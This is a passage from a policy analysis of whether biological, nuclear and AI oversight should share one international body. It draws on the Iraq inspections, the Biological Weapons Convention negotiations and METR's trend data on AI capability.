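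Divided budgets make all this harder to manage as well as to measure. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said that scattered responsibility and poor coordination give health agencies competing interests and stop the government from setting clear priorities. That is an argument for consolidation, but Mauroni thinks Congress will never allow an integrated biodefence budget because its members like having separate pots of money for different groups. The governments that paid for a merged international agency might do the same and earmark their contributions for AI-related biology. The agency's biology budget could then grow while routine disease surveillance shrank, even if the biology budget as a whole were ring-fenced.

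## Weapons inspections in Iraq and the divide between nuclear and biological teams

The first international case began in 1991, when the UN Security Council nearly put nuclear, biological and chemical inspections in Iraq under one new body, then decided to divide them. For more than seven years, a combined biological and chemical inspectorate worked there alongside a separate nuclear one.

### How the Security Council divided the work

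Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The cease-fire terms in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to give up any nuclear weapons programme. Other countries would be allowed to buy Iraq's oil again once the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

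The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It gave the nuclear work to the director general of the IAEA, Hans Blix, and told UNSCOM to assist him. UNSCOM also had power over nuclear inspections, because only its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, could choose which undeclared sites to inspect.

In a later interview for Yale University's oral history of the UN, Sir David Hannay, who was the British ambassador to the UN when the resolution was drafted, recalled that the first draft had lumped all the weapons together (Hannay, 2000). He and his American colleague Thomas Pickering, prodded by the French and the Russians, concluded that handing the nuclear work to UNSCOM would damage the IAEA. Iraq had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and policing that treaty was the agency's job. The two ambassadors persuaded their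 governments to change the draft.

The agency seems to have had little to do with this. According to *Hans Blix* (Blix, 2000), nobody in New York or Washington consulted the IAEA, and its staff knew nothing about the early drafts that supposedly made them furious. The resistance over turf therefore came from states. Hannay objected to what the IAEA would lose, and he was satisfied once it had kept its role. But he had a good reason to protect the agency, because it inspects nuclear material in many other countries. Governments might have taken those inspections less seriously if the Council had pushed the IAEA aside in its most important case.

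The Council wanted the IAEA's technical skills without involving the agency's members and their politics. Ekeus (1998) explained in *Rolf Ekeus* that the resolution named the director general, rather than the agency, so that the IAEA's governing board could not start negotiating over the inspections.

### The IAEA after its failure in Iraq

The IAEA was in a weak position because its inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before the war and missed a large nuclear weapons programme. They went only to sites that Iraq declared, and their reports on the country were favourable. Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, said that Iraq had tested uranium enrichment equipment in the building next to a reactor that the IAEA inspected (*Robert Gallucci*, 1998). The agency's staff later estimated that Iraq could have built a bomb with one more year of work.

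Blix argued in 1991 that the IAEA could have found the programme too if it had been given UNSCOM's intelligence, powers and political support. Gallucci, who often criticised the agency, agreed. But Ekeus remembered the IAEA as an organisation under threat, because some people wanted to cut its responsibilities drastically and build an alternative institution.

Some admirers of UNSCOM also suggested a permanent UN body that would verify everything. According to Blix, no government ever proposed this, but he and his colleagues opposed it. The IAEA already had about 600 people in Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectorate had several hundred in The Hague, so he saw no need to duplicate them in New York. He suggested instead that the IAEA report to the Security Council, and he began reporting to it once a year.

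The risk of duplication was a fair objection to adding a third inspectorate, but not to a true merger, which would have moved the inspectors from Vienna and The Hague into the new body. A merger would, however, have taken away one of the IAEA's main tasks. Blix was probably protecting turf as well as giving sound advice. His position did not decide the matter, because no government was pushing for the change.

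The threat also made the IAEA better at its job. In 1991 Blix told its board that inspectors needed more access to sites, information and the Security Council. The agency made the changes it could make alone, then drafted a stronger inspection agreement, which its members approved in 1997. By 2000 some thirty or forty states had accepted it. Blix (2016) again traced the reforms to the experience in Iraq. The IAEA might have reformed without a rival after such a public failure, but UNSCOM showed governments what tougher inspectors could find.

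### Arguments over sites, intelligence and publicity

Ekeus and Blix were old friends, but they read the resolution differently. Blix thought it gave the IAEA an independent mandate for nuclear inspections, and he resented UNSCOM's staff for taking steps he considered his to take. UNSCOM's staff thought they had some responsibility for all the inspections.

They also disagreed about how to treat Iraq. Ekeus (2000) said in a later interview, *Rolf Ekeus*, that the IAEA was used to friendly cooperation with governments and presumed Iraq innocent until proven guilty, while he presumed the opposite. Kay (2000), who led inspections for the IAEA, gave an example in *Interview with David Kay*. In June 1991, Blix's rule was to tell the Iraqis where a team would go at least 24 hours ahead, and 48 if possible. That gave them time to move equipment or find a reason to refuse entry.

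That month an American analyst had noticed in satellite photographs that the Iraqis were digging up large objects they had buried near their main nuclear research centre. Kay's team went to look for them, but the United States would not let the inspectors show the photographs to the Iraqis. After a week of refusals, Kay stopped giving his Iraqi escorts exact destinations. He said only that the team was going "toward" a base it had visited before, which he planned to drive past. When guards stopped the team at the gate of another base, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of trucks leaving from the back. The team chased the trucks and photographed their cargo before Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium.

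Blix remembered the discovery differently. He said that inspectors on the agency's first inspection, a few weeks earlier, had noticed freshly painted floors in a bombed building, and that analysis then revealed the calutrons. Kay said the first inspection had found nothing. Both accounts could be partly true if the laboratory results came back after the team had left.

Governments gave their intelligence to UNSCOM, whose staff analysed it and chose the targets. UNSCOM also ran the aircraft and the Baghdad office. Ekeus said that this arrangement protected the IAEA from political confrontations with Iraq. The IAEA's analysts could ask Ekeus to designate a site, and he usually agreed, but sometimes refused because it might expose another operation. Eventually, intelligence services began briefing the IAEA's staff in Vienna directly.

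The worst argument was over publicity. Kay's team learned that Iraq had secretly put its own fuel into a reactor under IAEA inspection and extracted a few grams of plutonium, which can be used in bombs. This was more embarrassing than the calutrons because it happened at a site the agency was supposed to be watching. Kay sent the news to both Vienna and New York. By Gallucci's account, the head of the IAEA's Iraq team, Maurizio Zifferero, said the agency would probably do nothing with it. Gallucci waited over a weekend, then passed a note to the UN Secretary-General, who told the Security Council. IAEA officials accused Gallucci of grandstanding and insisted that future reports go through Vienna first.

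Gallucci was not a neutral witness, but he also said that Blix changed course within about six weeks and that the two bodies went on to work together very effectively. Blix thought the friction had never made the inspections less effective. The friction may even have helped in this case, since the plutonium report reached the Council only because a second organisation had a copy. In a merged inspectorate, one director could have held the report back. But a single director who shared Ekeus's suspicions could also have ended the advance warnings sooner.

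### Fast results on nuclear weapons, slow ones on biology

This table compares what Iraq first declared with what the inspectors found. The figures come from Ekeus's second interview, *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), and the last column gives Blix's summary of what most experts believed in 2000.

| Weapons | Inspectors | Iraq's first declarations | Main discoveries | Beliefs in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA, with UNSCOM choosing undeclared sites | No weapons programme | Uranium enrichment and bomb designs, mostly in 1991 | No weapons left |
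| Chemical | UNSCOM | 60% or 75% of its weapons (Ekeus gives both) | A secret programme to make the nerve agent VX | Some weapons possibly left |
| Biological | UNSCOM | Nothing | A full weapons programme, in 1994 and 1995 | Least known, with a fair amount suspected |
| Missiles | UNSCOM | Half its Scuds, a quarter of its whole capability | Secret production of Scud-type missiles | A few missiles left |

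UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records Iraq's declaration in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. The inspectors took four years to disprove this. One of the sites they visited was Al-Hakam, which the Iraqis said made chicken feed. It was far from any town and had a double fence, guard towers and cages large enough for monkeys. When UNSCOM asked for the building's plans, the Iraqis handed over drawings of the walls, floor and ceiling but said they had lost the part that showed the ventilation. Ekeus took this as a sign of a weapons plant, which needs special ventilation to keep germs from escaping. His staff also found that Iraq had imported expensive air filters, which Iraqi officials said protected farmers from the smell of cows.

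In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for war, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted to the weapons as well after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of its weapons programmes, defected in August. Ekeus stressed that UNSCOM had told the Security Council about the programme before the defection. In 1996 the inspectors had Al-Hakam blown up.

Nuclear inspectors found their main evidence four years before the biological inspectors did, but this does not mean that UNSCOM neglected biology, because nuclear work leaves traces of radiation that make it easier to detect. For example, American laboratories found particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of some American hostages whom Iraq had held at its nuclear research centre before releasing them. Biological traces were much harder to identify with the methods of the time. UNSCOM took samples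 at Al-Hakam in 1991 and found nothing suspicious, but new DNA tests a few years later found anthrax in the old samples.

Governments also knew very little about the Iraqi biological programme in 1991, so they could not tell the inspectors where to look. Ekeus had trouble finding experts because only six or seven countries supplied almost all of them. The IAEA could recruit most of its inspectors from its own staff, whereas UNSCOM had to ask governments to lend people. A separate biological body would have faced the same problems unless it had existed before the war.

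There is some evidence of agenda crowding. Gallucci said that he and Ekeus were particularly interested in nuclear weapons at the start, and that he knew nothing about the biological programme. But nobody has shown that UNSCOM moved money or inspectors from biology to other work. Having several subjects in one body may also have helped the biologists, who could use the same spy plane, helicopters and analysts as the missile and chemical teams.

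### The collapse of 1998 and 1999

By the late 1990s, UNSCOM and the IAEA shared a monitoring centre in Baghdad with more than 100 staff. About twenty were scientists, who made unannounced daily visits to nuclear, chemical, biological and missile sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. About 150 cameras monitored the sites between visits.

Richard Butler succeeded Ekeus in 1997, and Iraq increasingly restricted the inspectors' access. In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back.

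UNSCOM's standing collapsed too. Governments paid most of its experts, and it depended on those governments' intelligence services. Blix said that the revelation of its close cooperation with Israel was damaging in the Middle East, although its rules allowed such contacts. According to The Independent's *Another kind of inspector called*, a 1999 BBC programme alleged that the United States and Britain had used UNSCOM's offices for unauthorised eavesdropping and its information to choose bombing targets.

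Ekeus admitted that he had approved listening to Iraqi communications because Iraq was spying on his inspectors and hiding weapons from them. He said several countries took part and it was never an American operation. He thought any later use of UNSCOM to spy for a government was "stupid beyond belief", because it let Russia and others attack the inspections. Blix did not know whether the spying allegations were true, but he said many members of the Security Council no longer considered UNSCOM viable. The Council replaced it in December 1999.

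Chemical, biological and missile inspections all stopped when UNSCOM left, and the damage to its reputation affected all three. But the nuclear inspections suggest that dividing this work among separate bodies would not have kept it going. The IAEA's inspections under Resolution 687 stopped at the same time, even though it was a separate organisation and the spying scandal was not about its inspectors.

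Iraq had treated the two bodies somewhat differently before the bombing. In November 1998 the Security Council condemned it for ending cooperation with UNSCOM and for restricting the IAEA. Blix thought the Iraqis probably disliked the IAEA less, perhaps because it had fewer conflicts with them. The advantage of being separate ended a few weeks later, when both groups of inspectors had to leave.

The IAEA had another legal basis for going to Iraq, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty still required the country to accept ordinary safeguards inspections. The agency had folded these into its wider work after 1991 and resumed them about a year after the withdrawal. Blix recalled that the first such inspection found no sign that Iraq had diverted nuclear material, but the agency warned that it could speak only about what it had seen. As before 1991, the inspectors were counting declared material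 and could not search for a hidden programme.

Separation therefore saved a small but useful part of the nuclear work. A separate chemical or biological body would probably have saved nothing, because Iraq had not joined the chemical weapons treaty and the BWC has no inspectors or verification system. Some nuclear inspection continued because an older treaty provided its own right of entry, which a merged agency could also have used if the treaty had remained in force.

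The IAEA also kept its staff, while UNSCOM's successor had to recruit almost from scratch. When Blix took charge of the successor in 2000, he said he did not yet have enough people to begin inspections, even if Iraq had agreed to them at once. Some Council members wanted him to hire no former UNSCOM staff. Ekeus later told a British inquiry that Britain had forced UNSCOM's dissolution "in spite of American doubts and hesitations", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

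### UNMOVIC and the proposal for a standing unit

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) reports that Secretary-General Kofi Annan first nominated Ekeus to lead it, but that the Security Council did not approve him. UNMOVIC had the same inspection powers as UNSCOM, and the IAEA kept the nuclear work. UNMOVIC's main reforms were meant to make it independent. The UN paid its staff, it had stricter rules for handling intelligence, and it received a steady income from 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's supervised oil sales.

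Iraq did not let UNMOVIC and the IAEA in until November 2002. They worked together for less than four months, found no evidence that Iraq had revived its programmes, and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. The United States then ran its own search and found no stockpiles. UNSCOM and the IAEA had evidently completed more of their work than people believed in 2000.

UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq, but it still had trained inspectors on call and the world's best knowledge of how to inspect biological sites. To keep these skills, an independent commission chaired by Blix asked the Security Council in its 2006 report, *Weapons of Terror*, to set up a small technical unit. The unit would advise the Council on weapons of mass destruction and organise inspections when needed, using a network of trained inspectors and laboratories.

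Blix had opposed a single verification body in the 1990s, but this proposal was much smaller. The IAEA and the OPCW would have kept their work, and the unit would have covered biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate. Neither agency would therefore have had much reason to resist it as an intrusion on its work.

The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007 without creating the unit. Fourteen members voted for the closure and Russia abstained, complaining that the Council had never formally established whether Iraq had disarmed. The same resolution ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq, but the agency continued its ordinary work around the world. Because UNMOVIC existed only for Iraq, nothing of it survived except its archives.

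The Council did not vote on the proposed unit, so its members never had to explain why they did not want it. Money was probably one reason. Iraqi oil revenue had paid for UNMOVIC, and Iraq's new government wanted to stop paying, so other countries would have had to fund a permanent unit. The United States had also lost faith in UN inspections before the war. Many developing countries were wary of giving the Security Council more power over disarmament, since its five permanent members have nuclear weapons and could veto any inspection of themselves or their allies. These objections have little to do with combining several kinds of weapon in one office, since they would apply almost equally to a unit that dealt only with biology.

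### What is left for biology

The UN can still investigate a suspected biological attack through the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The General Assembly asked for it in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. Any member state can report that someone has used chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General then decides whether to send a team, and chooses its members and the laboratories that test its samples from those that governments have nominated.

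The mechanism's best-known investigation was in Syria in 2013. Åke Sellström, a former UNSCOM inspector, led experts from the OPCW and WHO, who confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The mission shows that separate organisations can quickly form a joint team without merging. But the OPCW supplied trained chemical inspectors, and no organisation employs equivalent biological inspectors. The Secretary-General has never sent a team to investigate a suspected biological attack.

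The experts on call have other jobs, and they need the consent of the country concerned unless the Security Council compels it to let them in. The mechanism's most serious limit is that it covers only the use of weapons, not their development or storage. It could not have exposed Al-Hakam, where Iraq was producing biological agents that, as far as anyone knows, it never used.

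## The Biological Weapons Convention, consensus and the pace of AI

Governments have tried twice to give the BWC a way to detect a programme like the one at Al-Hakam. The first attempt began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001. The second followed a conference in December 2022 and was due to finish in December 2026. In both, a single objection could block a decision, so they help show whether a body with that rule could keep up with AI.

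### How one state can stop a decision

At BWC meetings the chair typically puts a paragraph on a screen and asks whether delegations can accept it. Silence counts as agreement, so a state can let text it dislikes pass by saying nothing, or stop it by objecting. In August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate said "we're not ready to green paragraph two", and the chair moved on.

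Delegates highlight text in green once they have accepted it in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have accepted it only in informal talks. If the whole document fails, states can go back on everything they accepted, even the green text (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). One objection on the last day can therefore undo years of work.

BWC members have allowed voting in the past. They hold a review conference every five years, and at an earlier one, the BWC States Parties' *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* let a simple majority settle procedural questions. On substantive questions, the president had to delay any vote for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. After that, two-thirds of those voting could decide, as long as they included a majority of the states taking part. But when members set up their current Working Group in 2022, they instructed it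 to work and adopt its final report by consensus.

This caution is reasonable because no court or police force can make a powerful state open its laboratories. Inspectors would probably get little help from a country that had been outvoted. Consensus at least ensures that every member finds the result acceptable.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. By March 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of them. Any member could also have asked for an investigation if it suspected another of cheating.

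The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would do little to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Most of the other delegations that had spoken wanted to finish the text, but not without the United States, and the talks broke up in August.

A review conference opened that November. Pearson and Sims (2002) blame its breakdown on the United States, which made a new proposal, two hours before the end, to terminate the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other members would not accept that, and on 7 December the conference adjourned for eleven months. The mandate still formally exists, and the decision that created the present Working Group explicitly leaves it unchanged, but nobody has negotiated under it since 2001.

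The consensus rule made it easy for one country to stop the protocol, but a vote would not have put inspectors into American laboratories. The American objection had some merit, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and UNSCOM's first samples from Al-Hakam had shown nothing suspicious. The protocol covered only biology, so combining several dangers in one institution did not cause its failure.

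### The Working Group since 2022

For two decades after that, the members mostly held meetings to exchange information. The review conference of December 2022 then created a Working Group to strengthen the treaty and gave it seven subjects:

- cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency, including the reports that members send each other
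- compliance and verification
- national laws and other steps to carry out the treaty
- help for a country attacked with biological weapons
- organisation, staff and money

The conference also wanted two new mechanisms, one to support cooperation and one to review scientific developments. It gave the group fifteen days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025.

Even if the BWC Working Group had fully succeeded, it would not have brought inspections. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, proposed another group to develop verification measures. That group would also have worked by consensus and reported to the review conference after next, due in 2032, thirty-one years after the first draft failed.

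The group missed its preferred deadline. In December 2024 its chair tried to start the two mechanisms early through a special conference, but Russia abruptly halted the talks (CBW Events, *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations*, 2024). The dispute was over whether a rule about the group's final report also applied to the mechanisms, which would have meant waiting for agreement on everything else. A year later, delegates spent three days of a five-day session reading through the draft report and had nearly finished page 9 of 29 (CBW Events, *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’*, 2025). Guthrie (2025) noted that the group would have to reconvene in 2026. The members added a five-day session in February but cut five days from the one planned for August.

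On the first day of the August session, delegations objected in the formal meeting to some paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked what the point was of sending diplomats to informal talks and ended the day early. On another day, delegates discussed the English word "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. They had to compare the treaty documents in six languages to confirm that it meant every two years.

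The disputes of substance were harder:

- **Exports.** Countries that sell biological equipment want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help someone make weapons. Some buyers want to be able to challenge refusals, and see many of them as economic sanctions. In the small group on this subject, the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany were on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China were on the other.
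- **Donors.** The United States did not want the fund for cooperation to take money from outside the treaty's membership. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.
- **Verification.** The United States questioned wording about whether future measures could be legally binding.
- **Consensus.** Russia wanted part of the new scientific mechanism to be tied to consensus. Germany wanted to mark the words "by consensus" as not yet agreed. The group went back to the chair's earlier text.

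By the end of the week, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of the text. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports measurable progress on the scientific mechanism but says export controls remained deeply contested. The group was further from success than the percentage suggests, because the remaining text included the hardest questions. Meyer compared the process to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

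Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process might collapse. CBW Events doubted that many states would pay for another four years of talks if these failed. The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message that AI and other advances were making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He noted that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no mechanism for cooperation. The next review conference, in 2027, will decide what to do with whatever the group produces.

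### Thirty hours of negotiation

The timetable in *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026), from UNODA, the UN disarmament office, scheduled two three-hour meetings a day for the final session. Over five days, that came to thirty hours, or about 0.7 of a day for each of the seven subjects. The table shows what would happen if the same session also had to cover AI and nuclear weapons. The last column counts the pairs of subjects that a state could link.

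| Agenda | Subjects | Days each | Hours each | Pairs to link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology only | 7 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 21 |
| One subject added for AI and one for nuclear weapons | 9 | 0.56 | 3.3 | 36 |
| Seven subjects for each danger | 21 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 210 |

The bottom row is probably more realistic than the middle one, because AI and nuclear weapons would each raise their own questions about verification, exports, money and staff.

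Speaking time is another limit. In February 2026 Meyer allowed each delegation three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph and two for its second, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks can progress only because most members don't comment on most paragraphs. If all 189 members used their three minutes on a single paragraph, they would need almost nine and a half hours, or more than a day and a half of meetings.

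These figures somewhat overstate the drawbacks of merging. Members choose how long to meet, so a larger institution could schedule more days. It could also hold several meetings at once, as the Working Group did in August when it split into small groups. But some delegations had only one person available for most of the week. Even Australia said it could not be in every room, and asked for time to study a paragraph it was seeing for the first time. It accepted the paragraph later that afternoon. A merged conference would save a poor country airfares, but if it had only one diplomat to cover AI, nuclear weapons and biology, that diplomat could not attend meetings on all three at the same time. The country might need much longer than Australia did to study a paragraph, or have to accept decisions it had not been able to follow.

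### AI's progress during the talks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the first week of the 2022 review conference, and GPT-4 the day before the Working Group first met in March 2023. One measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

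| Date | The Working Group | Tasks that a leading model could do half the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Holds its first session | About 5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| December 2024 | Russia halts talks on the two mechanisms | About 40 minutes (OpenAI's o1) |
| Late 2025 | Misses its preferred deadline | Nearly 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The length grew almost sixtyfold in less than three years, and models have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported a record of 174 that November, ahead of the earlier trend.

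METR's tasks are mostly in software, so they do not measure how much an AI model could help someone make a weapon. Meyer did raise this risk when opening the August session, citing reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature and warning of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent misuse. That week OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to brief delegates on what their systems could do in biology, in a 45-minute slot before the day's negotiations began (UNODA, 2026).

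Much of a treaty doesn't have to change as fast as the technology. The BWC bans biological agents and toxins for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers a virus designed by AI. A rule that inspectors may enter a laboratory, or that states must report certain accidents, could also last for decades, although slow negotiation would delay its start.

Other rules can go out of date within months, including tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, limits on the computing power used for training, and lists of genetic sequences that DNA companies should refuse to make for unknown customers. If the seven-month doubling continued, the length of task that AI could handle would more than triple between the annual reports planned for the new scientific mechanism, and grow almost four hundredfold between five-yearly review conferences. Diplomats could not sensibly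 negotiate those limits and lists line by line, so they would have to let specialists update them and leave emergencies to someone who can act in days. The US government acted that quickly in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

### Several kinds of weapon on one agenda

Issue linkage, in which states block progress on one issue to win concessions on another, could slow a merged institution even if it had plenty of time. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, for example, has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. Its 65 members work by consensus, and its agenda includes nuclear disarmament, weapons in space and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

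In 1995 the members of the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons. The talks lasted a few weeks in 1998. China would not let them resume unless the conference also negotiated on weapons in space, and the United States refused. This disagreement blocked negotiations on both subjects without either country having to object to the nuclear talks themselves.

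Linkage explains only some of the deadlock. China relaxed its demand in 2003, and in May 2009 the members agreed on a plan that included the nuclear talks. Pakistan then stopped the conference from carrying out the plan because it feared that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent lead in nuclear material. Pakistan would have had the same objection even if the nuclear talks had been the only item on the agenda.

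The conference had also succeeded with a crowded agenda. It finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, when the end of the Cold War had improved relations between the great powers. In 1996 India blocked the conference from adopting a ban on nuclear tests, but Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got round India's veto but did not bring the treaty into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India.

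The BWC talks show the more useful side of linkage. Many developing countries care most about access to equipment and training, while others care most about the scientific mechanism. Negotiators have therefore developed the cooperation and scientific mechanisms as a pair, and in August they reordered paragraphs to make the two texts match. Some states might never have accepted the scientific mechanism without the cooperation mechanism. A merged institution would give states more to trade. For example, a country could accept inspections of its laboratories in return for access to advanced AI.

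Suppose that a biological agreement and an AI agreement each have an independent 50% chance of passing. Separate talks would produce one agreement on average, with a 75% chance of at least one. A package that needs consensus on both would have only a 25% chance of passing, so it would produce half an agreement on average. Trades between the two issues would have to double the package's chance to 50% just to match the average from separate talks, and the risk of ending up with nothing would still be 50%, compared with 25% for separate talks.

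Old rivalries might also spread to subjects they have not yet affected. Pakistan, which blocked the nuclear talks in the Conference on Disarmament, led the BWC small group on science in August and brought several paragraphs to agreement. India helped lead the group on exports. Both countries might find it harder to cooperate like this if the same institution were also negotiating limits on their nuclear material. Adding AI would probably also worsen the argument over exports, by adding complaints about American controls on advanced chips to the existing ones about biological equipment.

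Some delegates have started to consider a narrower forum rather than a broader one. According to CBW Events, individual diplomats have suggested working through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Unlike the BWC, the Protocol doesn't promise scientific cooperation, so negotiators wouldn't have to balance two mechanisms. But it covers only use, so an agreement under it might do little about secret production.

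### Deadlock over single subjects

Talks on a single kind of weapon have often failed too. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final document at their 2015 review conference because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document over its references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The spring 2026 conference in New York also seems to have ended without consensus. Three months later, Bencini told the Working Group that the BWC's 2022 conference was still the only one of its kind to have reached consensus.

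The talks on autonomous weapons are an even closer comparison, since they involve AI but neither biological nor nuclear weapons. They are held under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members also work by consensus. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that in November 2026 the treaty's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. States have discussed the subject there since 2014, so keeping AI separate from other dangers has not made these talks fast.

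These failures support the main reply to the worry about speed, which is that delay comes from rivalry between states and from the consensus rule, which lets any state block a decision. Merging would make those problems worse mainly if the new institution kept that rule or negotiated every subject as one package.

### Votes and technical annexes

Some weapons inspectorates avoid the problem by voting. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the team had to close. Seven months later, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation do this work itself. In April 2020 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Under a consensus rule, Russia could also have stopped the OPCW from taking over the work.

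The IAEA's board can act even faster. On 12 June 2025, less than two weeks after the agency sent members its report on Iran, the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations on nuclear inspections. But the vote did not give the inspectors better access. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in early July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

Allowing decisions by majority vote does not guarantee speed either. WHO's members can adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority, but they are still negotiating part of their pandemic agreement and now hope to finish in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

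Technical annexes let states update a treaty's details without asking every parliament to ratify the changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that states must declare in an annex. If the OPCW's 41-member executive council recommends a change to the list, it takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days. If one does, all the member states decide, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the member states agreed to add that family of chemicals to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020.

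Twenty-seven months is fast for a treaty but very slow for AI. A merged institution would probably need something closer to the emergency procedure in the draft AI treaties, which lets a technical director act before the council approves. It could use that procedure for AI tests and thresholds while keeping consensus for new prohibitions or inspection rights. That way, a slow biological committee would not have to delay a change to an AI limit.

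Getting states to accept such a procedure would be difficult. In August, the Working Group could not agree on whether to include the words "by consensus" in the rules for an advisory scientific mechanism. States with strong AI industries would have much more to lose from giving a director or a majority of other governments power over their companies.

### Who would resist a merger

A merger would most obviously affect the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), which the new institution might absorb or replace. There seems to be no public sign that the unit opposes a merger, and it would have little power to stop one, because the treaty's members decide its tasks and budget. It helps the chair prepare documents, which may give it a little influence over wording, but it cannot block a decision.

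The reforms proposed in the 2025 draft would have strengthened the unit by raising its staff from four to seven and letting it continue without needing renewal every five years. Members would also have kept exploring "a dedicated organization or other international agency" to support the treaty. That wording does not mention AI or nuclear weapons, but it could cover an existing or shared agency. It would be unfair to accuse the unit of protecting its own position without evidence that it had tried to weaken these plans.

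There is much better evidence of resistance by governments. CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. In October, Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to review the UN mechanism for investigating suspected chemical and biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet. The request may have been meant to improve the mechanism or to weaken it.

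Countries other than Russia and Iran are also obstacles. The United States ended the 2001 negotiations, and in August 2026 it was the only delegation to speak against widening the pool of donors. Exporting countries defend their freedom to refuse sales, and importing countries resist rules that might make buying equipment harder.

Little of this resistance is about protecting posts or budgets. Russia would presumably still want a veto over who inspects its laboratories even if it kept every post and dollar it now has in the UN system, and the United States would probably still want to protect its companies' secrets. These governments are protecting their own freedom of action, so promising to preserve the ISU or its budget would do little to win them over. None of them has had to take a position on merging biological oversight with AI and nuclear oversight. Their behaviour in the BWC suggests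 that they would object to giving such an institution strong powers, but it does not show whether they would object to a shared secretariat without those powers.

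## The World Health Organization and rival bodies

WHO is a better test of whether existing institutions resist rivals than the BWC's tiny support unit, because it has thousands of staff, a director-general who can make proposals, and a constitution that makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". After COVID-19, a panel of former leaders and health experts proposed a separate political body for pandemics, the Global Health Threats Council, and WHO responded with its own plan.

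### A council of presidents and prime ministers

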